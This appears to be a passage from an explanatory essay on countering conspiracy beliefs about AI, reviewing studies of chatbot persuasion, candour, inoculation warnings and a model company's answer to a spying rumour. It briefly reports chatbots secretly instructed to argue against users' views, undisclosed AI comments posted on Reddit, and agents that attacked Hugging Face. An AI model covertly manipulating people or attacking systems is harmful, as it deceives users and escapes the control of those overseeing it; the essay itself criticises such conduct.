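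Ordinary use of chatbots probably changes minds much less than these experiments suggest, in either direction. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. After four weeks, they instructed some people's chatbots to argue secretly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. One open conversation on the subject shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The secret campaign had little effect because people's conversations rarely gave the chatbot a chance to argue. People who suspect a plot may be just as unlikely to ask a chatbot to argue them out of it.

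The experiment provides useful evidence about the popular suspicion that a company could use a chatbot to secretly steer its users' opinions. It detected a real effect, but the effect on any one user was tiny, at least for one political issue over two months.

### Using AI to reassure people about AI

None of these experiments focused on theories about AI, in which the accused company also makes the chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is spying on them learns very little from a "no", because a company that was spying would presumably train its model to deny it, just as the NSA denied its secret programmes. Facts that the user can check elsewhere are better evidence, whoever supplies them.

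Researchers have tested whether it matters that the persuader is an AI, with conflicting results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Everyone was talking to GPT-4o. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no significant difference. However, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly believed their partner was human, and 21% suspected an AI.

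In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used more elaborate deceptions, adding delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the chatbot seem human. Their 554 British and American participants believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and had negative views of the vaccine. Belief fell by 7 points among people who thought they were arguing with an AI and by 13 among those who thought they were arguing with a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in how far belief fell.

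Exclusions may explain part of that gap. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people in the "human" group who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced that group's fall from 13 points to about 9. The researchers attribute the conflict with the earlier study to the personal importance of health and to growing wariness of AI. Both explanations would apply at least as strongly to someone who fears that AI is watching them.

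A chatbot's arguments are less persuasive to people who are suspicious of AI, but they still have some effect. In the 2024 experiments, belief still fell by an estimated 10 points or so among people with minimal trust in AI. But someone who merely thinks AI is unreliable may accept a chatbot's facts about the Kennedy assassination more easily than its facts about its own maker.

People's impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to its honesty. In the first study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory, and by only 0.37 after one that argued against it. It is therefore reasonable for a user to distrust a chatbot even when it is friendly, well informed and reassuring. There is also a practical obstacle, because someone who thinks a company's staff read users' conversations would have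 to reveal that suspicion in one of those conversations.

Since people may find a human more persuasive, a company might be tempted to hide its use of AI. But secretly using AI to persuade people is close to what the theories allege. In 2025, users of a debating forum on Reddit learned that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments there and passed them off as written by people. The moderators and many users were furious. If a company were caught doing the same to calm fears of AI, it would give people who suspect a plot real evidence of secret manipulation.

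It is safer to have a person deliver the message openly than to use an AI model. Boissin and colleagues think a human expert would do as well as the model if they could gather the same facts and present them as calmly, though few people could find so many so quickly. A journalist or librarian could use AI for that research, then check it and take responsibility for it under their own name.

### Candour about drawbacks

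Persuasion aims to change a current belief, but candour may matter more for whether people believe the next announcement. The best evidence on candour comes from research on vaccine communication. For *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read clear information about its good or bad features.

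Openness about a vaccine's bad features made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* quotes Petersen as calling the hesitancy that openness creates "reason-based". Someone who hesitates because of a rare side effect can discuss how rare it is, while people who hesitate because the authorities seem evasive have nothing definite to discuss.

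These results are compatible with the survey by Zhao and colleagues, in which the perceived transparency of AI was unrelated to conspiracy beliefs. That is because their sample question was about understanding AI's decisions, not about anyone's openness. Someone may understand the mathematics behind a chatbot and still have no idea who reads their conversations. Making AI easier to understand could therefore leave suspicion unchanged, even if an honest account of a company's conduct reduced it.

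Candour means expressing doubt in proportion to the evidence. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans on a 2025 change to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's website. The agency had said that vaccines do not cause autism. Its new wording emphasised that a link could not be ruled out, which conveyed more doubt than the evidence supported. Participants who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier, trusted the agency less, and were more inclined to accept conspiracy theories and other forms of science denial than those in the comparison groups.

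Proportion is harder to judge for AI. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but whether AI could kill everyone is a prediction on which experts disagree sharply. A scientist who presents both with the same confidence will either understate what has happened or overstate what is known about the future. People who hear the scientist fail to defend the prediction may then doubt that the attack happened.

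A British trial gives some reason to think that admitting uncertainty does little to reduce trust. In April 2021, researchers gave UK adults either a message designed to persuade them to take a COVID vaccine or a balanced one about its benefits, risks and unknowns. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, people trusted the balanced message no less, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted it slightly more. The trial's own report, *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, cautions that its messages mostly expressed uncertainty as a range of numbers, and that some other experiments found that conflicting or changing information did reduce credibility. The uncertainty about AI largely involves conflicting information, with Dario Amodei warning of disaster and Jensen Huang complaining of too much alarm. Describing this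 disagreement may therefore make a speaker somewhat less credible, but hiding it would hardly work because both men are on the news.

People who distrust an authority often say that it left something out. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID vaccine. More than a third (265) said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 61% felt that key information was missing, and 91% blamed communication they could not understand. People can be wrong about what changed their minds, but a company that published every detail of its data practices in forty pages of legal language might satisfy those who felt information was missing while confusing more people.

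### Warning people in advance

Another approach is to prepare people before they meet a misleading argument. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. In *Prevention is better than cure* (2017), Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas found that arguments against anti-vaccine conspiracy theories protected people's intention to vaccinate a child when read before the theories, but not after.

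A very short warning can reduce how far an AI model shifts people's political views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested one on 3,208 Americans who were about to discuss politics with a model instructed to change their minds. The warning was that AI models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Without it, people moved about 8 points out of 100 towards the model's position. The warning cut that shift by 48%, and also telling people which side the model would take did not reduce it significantly further. The warning did not significantly lower people's general trust in AI.

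Warning people that an AI is biased does not always protect them from its influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) cites an earlier finding that biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes even when the users knew about the bias.

The more serious objection is that a warning may make people resist true claims as well. Orchinik and Rand did not test this, but DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested something similar in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and told it to remain truthful. Some participants first read a warning that the model's training favoured sources from the opposing party, beside a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.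 The warning made the correction 28% smaller. Participants who saw it also wrote longer and more argumentative replies, and trusted AI less afterwards.

Suppose one warning had both effects, cutting misleading persuasion by 48% and truthful persuasion by 28%, and both kinds of conversation would otherwise move people equally far. The warning would make beliefs more accurate overall only if more than about 37% of persuasive conversations were misleading (0.28 divided by 0.76). It might therefore do more good on a website with many propaganda bots than on one where most people want help with their taxes. The real threshold could be quite different, because the two studies used different warnings and subjects.

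Other ways of encouraging doubt have the same weakness. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players to recognise misinformation. When the true and false news items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call both kinds false, but no better at telling them apart.

In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, researchers asked people to consider their reservations about something they believed. This weakened conspiracy beliefs, but it weakened other beliefs about as much, including the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism. On average, the most conspiracy-minded participants did not change their minds.

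Warnings that accuse somebody are probably the riskiest. The message about party bias reduced the correction significantly more than a neutral note saying that models can be biased and that AI companies try to fix it. Telling people that "foreign trolls" or "AI companies" are behind what they read may likewise teach them to judge a claim only by who makes it. A warning about surveillance theories could instead describe the faulty reasoning, by explaining that proof of one secret programme does not prove that another exists and that a claim about motive needs its own evidence. After a good warning, people shown a list of real and invented surveillance programmes would accept fewer of the invented ones and just as many of the real ones.

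### Answering the claim that a model spies on its users

Imagine a company whose AI assistant is the subject of a rumour that it spies on its users. The company keeps conversations for 60 days. Software scans them for threats of violence, and staff read the ones it flags. The app cannot use a phone's microphone unless the user presses a button, and the company does not sell conversations to advertisers. It could begin with a flat denial:

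> Our model does not spy on you. These claims are false.

A company that denies spying on its users may sincerely believe the denial, because by "spying" it means secretly turning on microphones. A user who learns that an employee has read her conversation will call that spying too, and will think the company lied. The denial would then look like James Clapper's "No, sir" to the Senate. Until then, it is weak evidence, like the chatbot's own "no". No experiment described here tested a flat denial about AI, so this judgement is based on the history of surveillance and on Bayes' rule.

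A public relations department might prefer something warmer:

> Your privacy is at the heart of everything we do. We use industry-leading safeguards to keep your data secure.

This message appeals to the company because nobody could prove it false, but it gives the user no fact to check and does not address the rumour. Vague reassurance backfired in experiments by Petersen and colleagues. Those experiments concerned vaccines and health authorities, but they give the company no reason to expect any benefit from this message.

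The third answer takes longer to read:

> We keep your conversations for 60 days. Software scans them for threats of violence, and our staff read the ones it flags. We may contact the police if we think someone is in immediate danger, and a court can order us to hand over what we hold. Some government orders are secret, and the law may stop us from saying whether we have received one. We do not sell your conversations. The app cannot hear you unless you press the microphone button. The data protection regulator can inspect our systems. A university laboratory that we do not fund tests the app every year and publishes the results.

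Some users will learn from this message that employees can read their conversations, and a few will probably stop using the assistant, much as openness about side effects made people less willing to take a vaccine. If the vaccine results carry over, those who stay will trust the company more. That is uncertain, because most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and may see even an admission as a tactic.

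The two plain denials about the microphone and advertisers belong there because the company knows the answers. If it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the app listens, it would repeat the mistake in the vaccine agency's new wording. But it cannot give a complete answer about secret orders, because American law lets companies publish the number of national security orders they receive only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. Explaining this gap is likely to do less harm than leaving readers to discover it, although the experiments on blacked-out documents did not test explanations. The sentence about secret orders will also look less like a confession if every AI company includes it, whether or not it has received one.

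None of these experiments tested the effect of naming who can check a company's statement. The argument for naming them is that lying is riskier for the company if an inspector would publish bad news. This requires the regulator and the laboratory to have the access that the message implies. A laboratory can record what the app sends from a phone, as the Northeastern team did when it looked for apps that listen, but it cannot see who reads the conversations once they reach the company. Only someone with access to the company's systems could check that.

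The message does not call the rumour a conspiracy theory, because part of it is true and experiments give little sign that the label changes anyone's mind. Staff who answer individual users should start from what each user has heard or seen. If a man tells the assistant about his holiday and then sees an advertisement for kayaks, a list of the data the advertiser used might explain it, but a general statement about privacy will not.

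A government agency that tests AI models could answer a similar rumour in the same way, by saying whether its testers ever see users' conversations, under what law, and which court or inspector can check. It would also have to keep the answer up to date, because a truthful denial would become false if the agency later obtained users' conversations.
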